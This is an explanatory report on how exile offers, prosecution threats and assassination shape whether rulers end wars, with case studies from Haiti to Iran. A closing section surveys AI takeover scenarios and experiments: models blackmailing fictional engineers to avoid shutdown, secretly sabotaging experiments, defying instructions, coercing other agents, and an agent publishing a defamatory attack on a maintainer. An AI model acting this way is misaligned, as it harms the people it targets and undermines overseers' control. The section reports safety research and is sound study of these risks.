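A leader making a calculated gamble should settle if he believes a promise that he will be safe afterwards. In the earlier illustration, the promise would put the leader of a mixed regime in the same position as the democrat, who settles. It would not recover lost soldiers or territory he thinks of as his country's, so a leader who gambles for those reasons should keep gambling.

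A laboratory contest could test whether fear of losing their post makes leaders keep spending on a losing contest. Each leader would manage a group's money. Some would get a bonus only if they kept the post, and others would get the same bonus whatever happened. If leaders with a guaranteed bonus gave up losing contests much sooner, fear of losing the post would be the likely reason, but if both kinds of leader kept spending, it would be hard to blame that fear.

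The results would still need careful interpretation. A leader who gambles because he cannot bear to accept losses may count losing office among them. A guarantee would remove that loss, so he might also gamble less. A promise of refuge abroad might do less for a leader who fears humiliation, since exile is a loss of status. A leader who keeps fighting after a believable promise may simply believe in the war.

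How leaders respond to past losses is a less reliable sign. A purely calculating leader should ignore past casualties unless his supporters will demand more in return for them. Prorok's finding that leaders made fewer concessions as casualties rose therefore fits both explanations.

Experimenters cannot threaten participants with exile or death. A player who might lose a small bonus may treat the contest as a game. A ruler who might be hanged has strong reason to think hard about the odds, but may be too frightened to think clearly.

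## Exile, immunity and threats against the ruler: when private deals end wars and when they fail

Governments have offered safety to rulers who might otherwise be hanged, in return for giving up power or ending a war. Whether a ruler accepts depends on how much he trusts the guarantee and how bad his prospects are without it.

In the earlier illustration, fighting on is worth −0.70 to the leader of a mixed regime, because he has a 15% chance of a late victory and otherwise faces disaster. Suppose a foreign government offers him refuge. Exile is worth 0.2 to him if the government keeps its promise and −1 if it hands him over. If he believes the promise will hold with probability *t*, exile is worth 0.2*t* − (1 − *t*) to him, so he does better by accepting exile than by fighting on when *t* is above 25%.

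So a desperate leader does not need much trust. With a 5% chance of victory, he would accept exile if he thought the promise had at least an 8% chance of holding. With a 30% chance of victory he would need 50%, and above 60% he would refuse even a promise he fully trusted. Offers of exile therefore work best on rulers who are about to lose anyway, when there may be little war left to prevent. Extra money makes little difference, since doubling the value of a safe exile to 0.4 lowers the trust he needs only from 25% to 21%.

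### Why the host country matters

A leader cannot safely rely on promises from his enemies at home, because they can arrest him once he has disarmed and left office. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric argues that exile gets round this commitment problem by putting the leader out of their reach. *The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric 2014), an early draft of this research, compares Idi Amin with Muammar Gaddafi. Amin's government had killed several hundred thousand Ugandans, but when his enemies closed in on Kampala in 1979 he fled to Libya and then settled comfortably in Saudi Arabia. Gaddafi faced a rebel advance on Tripoli in 2011 and several countries offered him refuge, but he refused to leave, and rebels killed him that October.

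Krcmaric's explanation is that hosts had become less reliable. A ruler in office can defy a foreign arrest warrant because he commands an army and his survival is at stake. Omar al-Bashir governed Sudan for ten years after the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued a warrant for him in 2009. A country that shelters a former ruler has much less at stake and little use for him, so even modest pressure from powerful governments may persuade it to give him up. A court can also indict him years after he leaves office. A ruler responsible for atrocities may therefore distrust an offer of exile even if no court is seeking him yet.

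Two cases cannot establish this, and Gaddafi differed from Amin in other ways. He still had loyal troops and a lot of money, while Amin's army had fallen apart. But the foreign governments that wanted Gaddafi gone made their promises hard to believe. Britain and France voted in February 2011 to refer Libya to the ICC, which issued a warrant for him in June. In July their foreign ministers suggested that he could stay in Libya if he gave up power, but neither could cancel the warrant.

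### Exile since Pinochet's arrest

In October 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, at the request of a Spanish judge. It was the first time a country had arrested another country's former leader for international crimes. Krcmaric treated the arrest as a shock to other leaders' expectations and compared who went into exile before and after it. He counted leaders as responsible for atrocities if agents of their state had deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group during their time in office. (He calls these leaders "culpable", a word Croco used for leaders responsible for a war.)

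Before 1998, leaders with atrocities on their record went into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders. Since then they have been about six times less likely to do so, according to *Should I Stay or Should I Go* (Krcmaric 2018). A test in the draft searched the years from 1960 to 2010 for the sharpest break in these leaders' rate of exile, without assuming a date in advance, and found it at 1997, the year before Pinochet's arrest.

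The timing is impressive, but leaders go into exile so rarely that the estimate depends on a small number of cases. The effect of the arrest also can't be separated from that of the treaty creating the ICC, which governments agreed in the same year. The end of the Cold War is a less likely explanation, since Krcmaric found no gap between the two groups of leaders from 1989 to 1997 either. Pinochet never went to prison. Britain sent him home on health grounds in 2000, and he died before any Chilean court had convicted him. Still, a ruler thinking about leaving office would have noticed that Pinochet lost more than a year of his freedom after visiting a friendly country.

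If rulers responsible for atrocities can no longer retire abroad, they have more reason to gamble on winning. Krcmaric's dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), reports that civil wars under such leaders have lasted significantly longer since 1998, while before 1998 their record made no clear difference. In the draft's estimates, a war under such a leader was about half as likely as other wars to end at any given time after 1998, and about four-fifths as likely before. Only the gap after 1998 was statistically significant. But a rough calculation from the same estimates suggests that the change between the two periods could easily be due to chance, whereas the change in exile probably was not, so the evidence on war length is weaker than the evidence on exile.

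The prospect of losing a safe retirement should also discourage leaders from committing atrocities. The dissertation found that leaders were about five times less likely to begin mass killings after 1998 than before. Much else changed after the Cold War, so some of this fall probably has other causes. But the argument is coherent, and Krcmaric's *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* suggests that deterring atrocities and prolonging wars may be "two sides of the same coin". A government that protects a brutal ruler to end a war makes later rulers less afraid of prosecution.

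Deterrence could also distort the comparison of leaders. If the threat of prosecution stopped the more cautious rulers from committing atrocities, those who still did would be unusually reckless and may be less willing to flee. Krcmaric tested for this by modelling the decisions to commit mass killings and to go into exile together, and found no sign that this distortion explained his results.

### Prosecution and the danger at home

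The threat of ICC prosecution affects a leader only if it adds to the danger he already faces. Prorok's *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice* (2017), a study of all civil conflicts between 2002 and 2013, found that active involvement by the court made a conflict significantly less likely to end when leaders faced a relatively low risk of punishment at home. The effect shrank as that risk grew. The finding held after she accounted for the possibility that the court gets involved in conflicts that are already harder to end.

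These results suggest that the court has the least effect on the leaders Goemans was most concerned about, who already expect punishment at home. It matters more to a leader who could otherwise have retired quietly. In the example, retirement at home is worth 0.4. If fighting on is worth −0.70, such a leader would settle unless he thought his chance of being imprisoned abroad was above 79%. But a ruler can fight many civil wars for years without much risk to himself, because they do not threaten the capital. If fighting on is worth 0 to him, a 29% chance is enough to make him continue.

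Rebel leaders seem to respond to the same legal changes by going abroad more often. In a draft study, *The Narrowing Path*, Kim (2024) found that rebel leaders responsible for serious crimes were more likely to go into exile if their home country had committed itself to punishing such crimes or if the ICC had intervened there. A head of state controls the police and courts at home, but a rebel leader has to bargain for an amnesty, and staying becomes more dangerous if the government can no longer offer one. Rebel leaders responsible for serious crimes also chose countries where they were less likely to be prosecuted.

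A leader can continue a war from exile. Of the 91 rebel leaders in Kim's data who went abroad, 75 kept their leadership positions while there. Gulbuddin Hekmatyar of Afghanistan led his movement from exile for 22 years. A government that offers a leader refuge to end a war also has to make sure the leader stops directing the fighting.

### Haiti, 1994: a promise that mostly held

General Raoul Cédras took power in a 1991 coup against Jean-Bertrand Aristide, Haiti's first democratically elected president. Under his regime, soldiers and paramilitaries killed an estimated 3,000 to 4,000 people. Haiti was not at war, but the US government wanted Cédras to give up power, as an enemy often wants a losing ruler to do.

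Cédras first agreed to go in July 1993. Under the Governors Island accord, he was to retire as army chief in exchange for an amnesty, and Aristide was to return that October. But the agreement lifted sanctions, foreign governments' main source of pressure, as soon as Haiti had a new prime minister. That happened in August, well before Cédras had to leave. Opponents of Aristide then stepped up their violence and murdered his justice minister, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Haiti* (1995), and the accord collapsed.

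In 1994 American officials offered Cédras several million dollars to leave. He thought their threat of invasion was a bluff and refused. On 18 September, while former president Jimmy Carter was negotiating with him in Port-au-Prince, Cédras learned that the invasion force was on its way, and he agreed to resign. American troops landed unopposed. He flew to Panama on 13 October, two days before Aristide returned.

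Cédras got an aircraft, a year's living expenses for himself and his entourage, and access to bank accounts that foreign governments had frozen. The United States also agreed to rent three houses from him and his family, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Gives Cedras a Lucrative Deal to Get Out of Haiti* (1994) reported. The White House denied that any of this was a bribe. American taxpayers paid most of the cost. Haiti gave up its chance to try him but got its elected president back without a battle. The rent and living expenses were tiny compared with the cost of an occupation by 20,000 troops.

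The legal protection was weaker than the financial terms. Aristide's government granted an amnesty for the coup but not for the killings that followed. In 2000 a Haitian court convicted the army's entire high command of murder in their absence and sentenced them to life imprisonment with hard labour, according to *Reversing Post-Raboteau Massacre Trial Impunity* (2020) by IJDH, a human rights organisation whose partner lawyers represented victims in the case. Cédras avoided prison by staying out of Haiti, because Panama, his host, had refused to extradite him in 1998. Human Rights Watch noted the refusal in *Panama Urged to Prosecute Haitian Coup Leaders* (1999), when it asked a new Panamanian president to reconsider.

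### Liberia, 2003: a promise that ended a war and then failed

President Charles Taylor of Liberia was fighting two rebel groups when he travelled to Ghana for peace talks in June 2003. On 4 June the prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, a war crimes tribunal backed by the United Nations, unsealed an indictment against him for his role in Sierra Leone's civil war. Ghana did not arrest him, and he flew home. Rodman (2017) cites this as an example of how prosecution can prolong a war, because the talks were meant to persuade Taylor to give up power.

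If the indictment prolonged the war, it did so only briefly. Taylor resigned on 11 August, with rebels advancing on his capital, and went to live in the Nigerian city of Calabar. The Liberian government and the rebels signed a peace agreement a week later. But fighting in the capital was heavy between June and August, so even a short delay may have led to many deaths. The indictment may instead have sped up Taylor's departure by convincing his supporters that he had no future.

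Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, had publicly promised not to hand Taylor to an international court. But after Taylor left, the tribunal's chief prosecutor said that West African leaders and the United Nations had assured his office that the indictment was not negotiable (UN News 2003). That same month, PBS (2003) noted that Nigeria might face strong pressure to give him up. Taylor probably knew that the promise was shaky, but with rebels at the edge of his capital, he had almost no chance of winning. By the figures in the example, even slight trust in the promise would have been enough to justify leaving.

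The promise lasted two years and seven months. Western governments, some of which had helped arrange Taylor's departure, pressed Nigeria to surrender him, and President George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until it did. Liberia's newly elected president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, formally requested him in March 2006. On 25 March Obasanjo told her that Liberia was free to take him into custody. Taylor disappeared from his house two days later, and Nigerian officers caught him at the Cameroonian border on the 29th, according to the chronology in Human Rights Watch's *Prosecutor v. Charles Ghankay Taylor* (2012). The tribunal later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

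Liberia got rid of Taylor, and its civil war did not resume when Nigeria gave him up. His victims in Sierra Leone got a trial, though the charges did not cover his crimes in Liberia. The harm fell mainly on people in later wars, because other rulers had good reason to trust offers of exile less after Taylor left office on a president's promise and still ended up in prison. It is hard to show that Gaddafi was thinking of Taylor when he refused to leave, but Gaddafi had known him for many years and had helped train his fighters.

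### Syria, 2024: a host that could resist pressure

Bashar al-Assad refused to step down through more than 13 years of civil war, and Krcmaric once listed him among the brutal rulers who would rather cling to power than live abroad. A rebel offensive that began on 27 November 2024 defeated his army in less than two weeks. Assad left Damascus on 8 December, and Russia gave him asylum on what it called humanitarian grounds.

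Assad survived and was living in Moscow, so Syria lost the chance to try him. He had little left to offer in a deal when he fled, although his departure may have spared Damascus a battle. Russia had a reason to hand him over, because it hoped to keep its military bases in Syria, but it had not done so when Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, visited Moscow in October 2025.

Assad's exile in Russia is consistent with Krcmaric's theory, which depends on Western governments being able to put pressure on the host. They had much less influence over Russia than over Nigeria. Vladimir Putin was also under an ICC warrant, so he had a personal reason not to set the example of surrendering a former head of state. Brutal rulers may find exile easier to trust when great powers are on bad terms, provided their patron is a rival of the governments that want them prosecuted. Assad had such a patron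 throughout the war and still stayed until his army collapsed, so the lack of a safe refuge cannot have been his only reason for fighting on.

### Japan, 1945: a victor with its own reasons to protect the ruler

The enemy itself may protect a ruler, who can then stay in the country. In July 1945 the Allies demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces without saying what would happen to Emperor Hirohito. By the night of 9 August the United States had dropped two atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had entered the war. Even so, Japan's six-man war council was split. Three members would surrender if the emperor kept his position, while the other three also wanted Japan to disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals, and avoid or limit an occupation. Hirohito sided with the first group.

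The American reply did not clearly accept that one condition. It placed the emperor under the authority of the Allied commander and left Japan's eventual form of government to the freely expressed will of its people. Hirohito decided this was good enough and ordered the surrender. Some army officers seized part of the palace on the night of 14 August to stop him from broadcasting the decision, but their coup failed by morning.

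Japan gave up its empire and armed forces and accepted an occupation that lasted until 1952. Hirohito lost his political power but kept the throne until his death in 1989, and the Allies never put him on trial. The Americans had promised very little, but they had their own reason to protect him because he could help the occupation govern Japan. In January 1946 the occupation's commander, Douglas MacArthur, warned Washington that prosecuting the emperor might provoke resistance that would require a million troops to contain. Taylor, by contrast, was of no further use to Nigeria once he had left Liberia.

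It is less clear whether an explicit promise would have ended the war sooner. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, wanted the July declaration to say that Japan could keep a constitutional monarchy under the existing dynasty, but President Truman issued it without those words. The promise might have strengthened the officials who wanted peace, but half of the council was still demanding more than that after both bombs had fallen. The deal was also not purely private, because many Japanese leaders saw the throne as the essence of the nation and believed that protecting Hirohito meant protecting Japan.

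### Threats that need a promise

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat has to give its target a choice. Someone who says "one more step and I shoot" must also convince the other person that he will not shoot if they stop. Without this assurance, the target has no reason to comply.

Reid Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025) argues that threats by powerful states often fail because the target believes the threat but expects to suffer even if it gives in. Pauly calls this an assurance dilemma, because steps that make a threat more credible tend to make it harder to believe that the target will be spared if it complies. A government that moves an army to the border and calls the enemy leader a criminal shows that it is serious, but it also gives him reason to think that it will come after him whatever he does.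 Pauly's cases are efforts to stop the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran.

Suppose the leader in the example thinks there is a 30% chance that an offer of exile is sincere, which is just enough for him to accept. The country making the offer then threatens to attack, which cuts his chance of victory from 15% to 5%, so he would now leave even if he thought the chance that the offer was sincere was only 8%. But if the threat also convinces him that the attackers mean to punish him wherever he goes, he might put that chance at 5%. He would then refuse an offer that he would have accepted before the threat.

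A demand that a ruler give up power is especially hard to accept. A ruler who gives up a province or a weapons programme can still have an army to protect him, but one who resigns loses the means to resist any later demand. He may also have little to lose by refusing, since leaving office could bring the same punishment that the other side threatens if he refuses.

In March 2003 George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq or face war. Bush's spokesman then said that American forces would enter Iraq even if Saddam left. Saddam stayed in Iraq. Leaving might have saved his life, but it would not have prevented the occupation, and he had no firm guarantee against later prosecution.

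In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to make President Slobodan Milošević withdraw his forces from Kosovo, but it did not require him to resign. An international tribunal announced his indictment for war crimes on 27 May, and he accepted the terms for ending the war a week later. The indictment did not stop him from making peace, probably because peace left him in office, where the tribunal could not reach him. He lost power the following year, and in 2001 the Serbian government sent him to The Hague.

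Cédras shows that even a ruler ordered to leave may give in if he believes both the threat and the promise of safety. He rejected American money when he thought the invasion was a bluff, but accepted an offer of safety once the invasion force was on its way. The negotiators also had no interest in punishing him, because they wanted him gone before Aristide arrived.

### The offers to Maduro

The United States had charged Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, with drug trafficking in 2020, and by August 2025 it was offering $50 million for information leading to his arrest. It then sent a large naval force to the Caribbean. Donald Trump and Maduro spoke by phone on 21 November. Reuters reported in early December, citing people briefed on the call, that Maduro had said he was willing to leave if he and his family received a full legal amnesty. He also wanted Washington to lift its sanctions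 on him and more than 100 officials, and the ICC to end its case against him. Under his proposal, his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, would run an interim government until new elections.

Trump rejected most of these requests, Reuters reported, but gave Maduro a week to leave with his family for a country of his choice. Maduro stayed past the deadline. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured him in a raid and flew him to New York to face trial.

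Maduro's requests suggest that he doubted whether a safe departure would lead to a safe exile. Trump could not grant one of the guarantees he wanted, because the ICC does not answer to the United States. Maduro would also have risked facing American charges if he went to a country willing to extradite him. But he may also have been bargaining for time, or may have thought Trump was bluffing, as Cédras had thought in 1994. Maduro had survived years of sanctions and American predictions that he was about to fall. If the Reuters account is right, the two sides agreed that he should leave but disagreed over the terms, and each may have expected the other to give way.

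Rodríguez took over within days, with most of the government still in place. The part of Maduro's proposal that concerned his colleagues therefore came about without him. Staying in office mattered more to them than keeping Maduro. A ruler who bargains over his own safety has to consider that the people around him might reach a separate deal.

### When the enemy kills the ruler

During Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, Trump wrote that the United States knew where Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was hiding but would not kill him, "at least not for now". This was a very weak assurance, because it set no conditions for sparing him and could expire at any moment. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a new war with nearly 900 strikes in 12 hours, and killed Khamenei on the first day.

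Iran's government survived. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, appointed Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who had been injured in the attack, according to the Hoover Institution. The attackers killed more than 250 senior Iranian figures, and Iranian missile fire fell by about 90% within a week. But Iran went on fighting and almost closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping, until Pakistan mediated a ceasefire on 8 April. The Revolutionary Guards, which protect the regime, remained intact, and Iran kept its enriched uranium (*Caught in its Own Doctrine*, Small Wars Journal, 2026).

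Once a ruler's enemies carry out a threat to kill him, they can no longer use it to influence him, and they have to deal with a successor who has seen what happened. Mojtaba Khamenei took office after his father was killed, during a war that Israel had started to change the regime, so he had little reason to think concessions would make him safe. The killing did not make the government collapse, though it may have weakened Iran enough to make it accept a ceasefire earlier. There is no way to know how long his father would have fought.

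In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed. Comparing countries whose leaders were assassinated with other countries would be misleading, because assassins often strike in places that are already unstable. Whether an attempt succeeds, however, is often a matter of luck. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off beside the place where he had been speaking. Jones and Olken found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed their target.

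Successful assassinations of autocrats made a move towards democracy about 13 percentage points more likely than failed attempts did. Successful assassinations also tended to intensify small conflicts, although there was some evidence that they hastened the end of large ones. Most of the attackers were individuals or domestic groups rather than enemy governments, so the results are only a loose guide to what happens when one state kills another's leader in wartime. They also do not measure how a threat affects a ruler who survives.

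Zaryab Iqbal and Christopher Zorn found in *The Political Consequences of Assassination* (2008) that a leader's assassination caused more unrest in countries without a regular procedure for choosing a successor. Iran had such a procedure and used it within nine days, during a war. Research on armed groups suggests something similar. Patrick Johnston found in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) that governments were more likely to defeat an insurgency after killing or capturing its leader. But Jenna Jordan found in *When Heads Roll* (2009) that older, larger and religious groups were more likely to survive such a loss. Unlike Iran, Angola's UNITA had depended heavily on its leader, Savimbi, and it made peace soon after his death.

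It is unclear what lessons other rulers draw from these deaths and arrests. Chkhaidze (2026), in *After Khamenei and Maduro, Putin knows he could be next*, argued that Putin had concluded from the fates of Saddam and Gaddafi that compromise with the West does not guarantee safety, and that he would escalate in Ukraine rather than accept defeat. This is a guess about Putin's thinking. A ruler could also conclude from Maduro's capture that he should accept the next offer of exile before it expires, especially if the United States cannot easily pressure the host country.

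## Could an AI threaten or buy a head of state: published scenarios and tests of AI models

The threats and offers described so far came from foreign governments, courts, rebels and generals. Some researchers think an AI system could one day make them too. No AI is known to have coerced or bribed a head of state, so the published scenarios are arguments about future systems. Researchers have observed much more modest behavior, such as AI models blackmailing fictional people, threatening other AI systems and changing volunteers' minds.

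The scenarios start from a misaligned AI. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour they like, and a system can earn those rewards while learning a different goal from the one they intended. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give the example of an AI player trained to collect a coin at the end of a video-game level. When researchers moved the coin, the player ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. That mistake was harmless, but a much more capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to hide the goal until nobody could stop it. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not achieve the goal once it was off.

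### What an AI could offer or threaten

Until robots can do most physical work, an AI outside human control would still need people to run power stations and make computer chips. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could get people's help by influencing their leaders. In a government with a strict hierarchy, it would only need to win over those at the top. An AI might persuade a dictator to do what it needs in exchange for technological or political advantages. It might also hack into computers to steal money for bribes or secrets for blackmail.

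This would be a private deal like those that endangered leaders have made with foreign governments. According to selectorate theory, a dictator with few supporters would be cheap to buy because he would need to compensate few people for the concession. But an AI might ask for things that seem harmless to the country, such as more data centres or looser regulation of AI. A leader could present these to the public as good economic policy, so even a democratic leader might not need to compensate anyone.

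*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares an uncontrolled AI to North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking. An AI could steal money in the same way to pay for larger projects, and could break into camera feeds and private communications to blackmail or manipulate its opponents. The paper does not discuss blackmailing a head of state. How useful a stolen secret is for blackmail would depend on the leader. Proof of a bribe might end a prime minister's career but do little harm to a dictator who controls the press and the courts. A recording of the same dictator planning to purge his generals, however, could lead them to kill him.

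An AI could also have power over a leader without knowing any secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies and armies that hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do. Eventually a country could not remove AI from its armed forces without becoming vulnerable, or switch off the systems that run its economy without destroying people's livelihoods. In their account, this happens through many small decisions that each seem sensible, and the AI never has to threaten anyone. But if a leader discovered that such a system was misaligned, the damage from switching it off could force him from office.

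### Autocrats and democrats as targets

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, argued that AI is especially dangerous to dictators because they have usually had more to fear from powerful subordinates than from popular revolutions. Generals, governors and relatives killed, deposed or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, he said, while no democratic revolution ever overthrew one. An AI adviser would be a subordinate more capable than the ruler, who would not know how to control it. Harari also thinks paranoid rulers are easy to manipulate, as their courtiers have long known.

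In another interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari said that an AI would need to manipulate only one person in a dictatorship. In the United States, an AI that learned to manipulate the president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies.

The historical records support part of this argument, since non-democratic leaders are much more likely than democratic ones to suffer exile, prison or death after losing office, which gives an AI more to threaten them with or protect them from. The records do not show that frightened rulers are easy to manipulate, and a ruler who trusts nobody may not trust a computer. The American institutions Harari listed would protect better against an AI trying to take over a whole government than against one that needed a single decision, such as an order the president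 can give alone.

Approaching any leader would be risky for the AI. Bengio and colleagues note that some people are hard to persuade, and that a failed attempt could reveal part of the plan. They suggest that an AI might first build trust, or nudge someone who is already choosing between two options towards the option that suits the AI. A leader might never notice such influence, and it would require no threat or deal.

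Harari told Spotmedia he thought it extremely unlikely that a single computer would decide to take over the world. He was more worried about human rulers using millions of AIs to watch their populations.

### Whether an AI would keep a bargain, or need one

Bengio and colleagues accept that people could make a mutually beneficial deal with an AI too weak to overpower them, but they expect it to last only until the AI became strong enough to take over. Similarly, two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each can destroy the other, but that restraint disappears if one finds a way to win with near certainty.

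Suppose keeping a deal is worth 0.4 to an AI and a successful takeover is worth 1. If it tries to take over and fails, people shut it down, which is worth 0. The AI does better by keeping the deal as long as its chance of success is below 40%. Now suppose the leader's side of the deal is to build data centres, and these raise the AI's chance of success from 20% to 50%. The AI then does better by breaking the deal. This is the commitment problem that arises when one side is growing stronger, except that here the leader strengthens the AI by keeping the deal.

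Generous, Cook and Pruet, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that governments could enforce such a bargain. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence requires an opponent that weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. Sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might have little effect on an AI that could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. This argument is strongest for an AI that has already escaped. Before then, an AI that acts to preserve itself has a great deal to lose from being shut down, and in the example only the threat of shutdown keeps it to the deal.

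A sufficiently capable AI might not bargain at all. Hendrycks and colleagues describe what they call a more direct route, in which an AI hacks humanoid robots, uses them to spread biological weapons, and rebuilds the infrastructure it needs once people can no longer resist. This would require much better robots than existed when they wrote. Deals with leaders therefore make most sense for an AI powerful enough to have something to offer but still dependent on human labour. Nobody knows whether there will be a period when AI fits that description, or how long it would last. Bengio and colleagues argue for caution because such catastrophes would be so severe, though they say their likelihood is very difficult to estimate.

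### Blackmail in fictional companies

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported tests of models from several developers working as agents, able to use tools such as email to carry out tasks. In fictional ethical dilemmas, some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. They recognised that a damaging secret gave them power and used it without being told to. This is evidence of both ability and inclination, but the researchers had designed the situation to make blackmail tempting.

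Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the causes of the blackmail and concluded that the safety training of Claude 4, the generation Anthropic had tested, consisted almost entirely of conversations and had not prepared the models to act on their own. They think the models treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The blackmail may therefore have been closer to playing a part than to pursuing a settled aim of survival, though such blackmail would still harm a real victim.

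Training could greatly reduce this behaviour. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training the model to give people thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked at least as well, with far less text. In another experiment, training on both documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

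A model can score low on the blackmail test and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. Advising a president during a war would be very different from anything in these tests.

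In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new kinds of failure in models from six developers. In one invented scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had access to the laptop of a founder who was closing his company and cheating his investors. In one run it helped him, then found stronger evidence of the fraud and sent details from his files to a lawyer. It later warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. This was whistleblowing rather than blackmail, because the model asked for nothing in return for its silence. An AI assistant that reads a leader's messages could expose him in the same way.

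In another scenario, models worked on an AI experiment that raised ethical concerns. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with it in 11 of 20 runs. The other 11 models interfered secretly in only one of 220 runs, though many interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these rates, because they had adjusted the scenario to draw out failures in a few of them. Gemini also often remarked that it might be in a test. Still, the results show that a model can, without threatening anyone, work around people who have overruled it.

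### An attack on a real person

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun tried to damage the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing graphs. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says he rejected the agent's code because the project requires the involvement of a person who understands the changes. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. The attempt failed, and the agent later apologised.

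Anthropic had called its own blackmail scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely, but Shambaugh thought his experience showed the danger was real. He believed that probably nobody had told the agent to attack him, but when he wrote, he did not know what instructions it had or who was running it (the operator later came forward). The case is therefore only moderate evidence of what agents are inclined to do without prompting. It is hardly any evidence that they could coerce a head of state, because most heads of state regularly read worse things about themselves and the agent had no damaging secret to use. Shambaugh was more worried about what a later agent could do with a real secret or a convincing fake picture.

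### Threats between AI agents

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether AI agents could influence one another. In three of their five settings, one agent asked a reviewer agent to approve something it should reject, such as code with a security flaw. The researchers told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they gave it tools that could disrupt the reviewer's work or increase the risk of harm to a named person in the scenario. The table shows how much each method raised the approval rate, in percentage points.

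| Method | All runs with the instruction | Runs in which the agent used the method as instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 31 | 36 |
| Persuasion | 19 | 18 |
| Coercion | 6 | 15 |

Coercion did worst on both measures. The first figure is low partly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce the reviewer in 95% of its runs. Smith and colleagues think the second figure is probably too high. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run, but the threats did not seem to help. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made a threat, yet it won approval 18% of the time, as often as Kimi and more often than Gemini or Grok.

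Reviewers that rejected a request after a threat usually pointed out the coercion and said it did not affect their decision. Those that approved a request never gave the threat as their reason. The arguments that came with the threat may have convinced them, or may have given them a way to give in without appearing to.

Threats had a larger effect when two agents had to agree on a meeting time. The agent making the threats got its preferred time in 54% of runs, but up to 45% ended with no meeting, which was worse for both sides.

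The researchers told the agents to make these threats, so the results are weak evidence of what the agents would do unprompted. The refusals do show that some models are much less willing than others to coerce on request. The study is even weaker evidence of how a ruler would react, because the reviewer had no office, freedom or life to lose. Smith and colleagues also mention earlier war games in which AI models made threats and carried them out, but those models were also playing a role.

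### Persuasion

An AI that could change a leader's mind would not need to threaten him, and there is much stronger evidence that AI can persuade people than that it can coerce them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a person.

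The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and been paid to research them. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Among people who had started out opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

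The advantage came largely from speed and volume. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A leader who reads long briefings from an AI would give it the conditions in which it does best.

The AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew a lot about the issue. Heads of state usually know more about the decisions they face than the participants did, and have staff to check what they hear. But the conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the experiments did not test the effect of consulting the same assistant every day for years, as a leader might.

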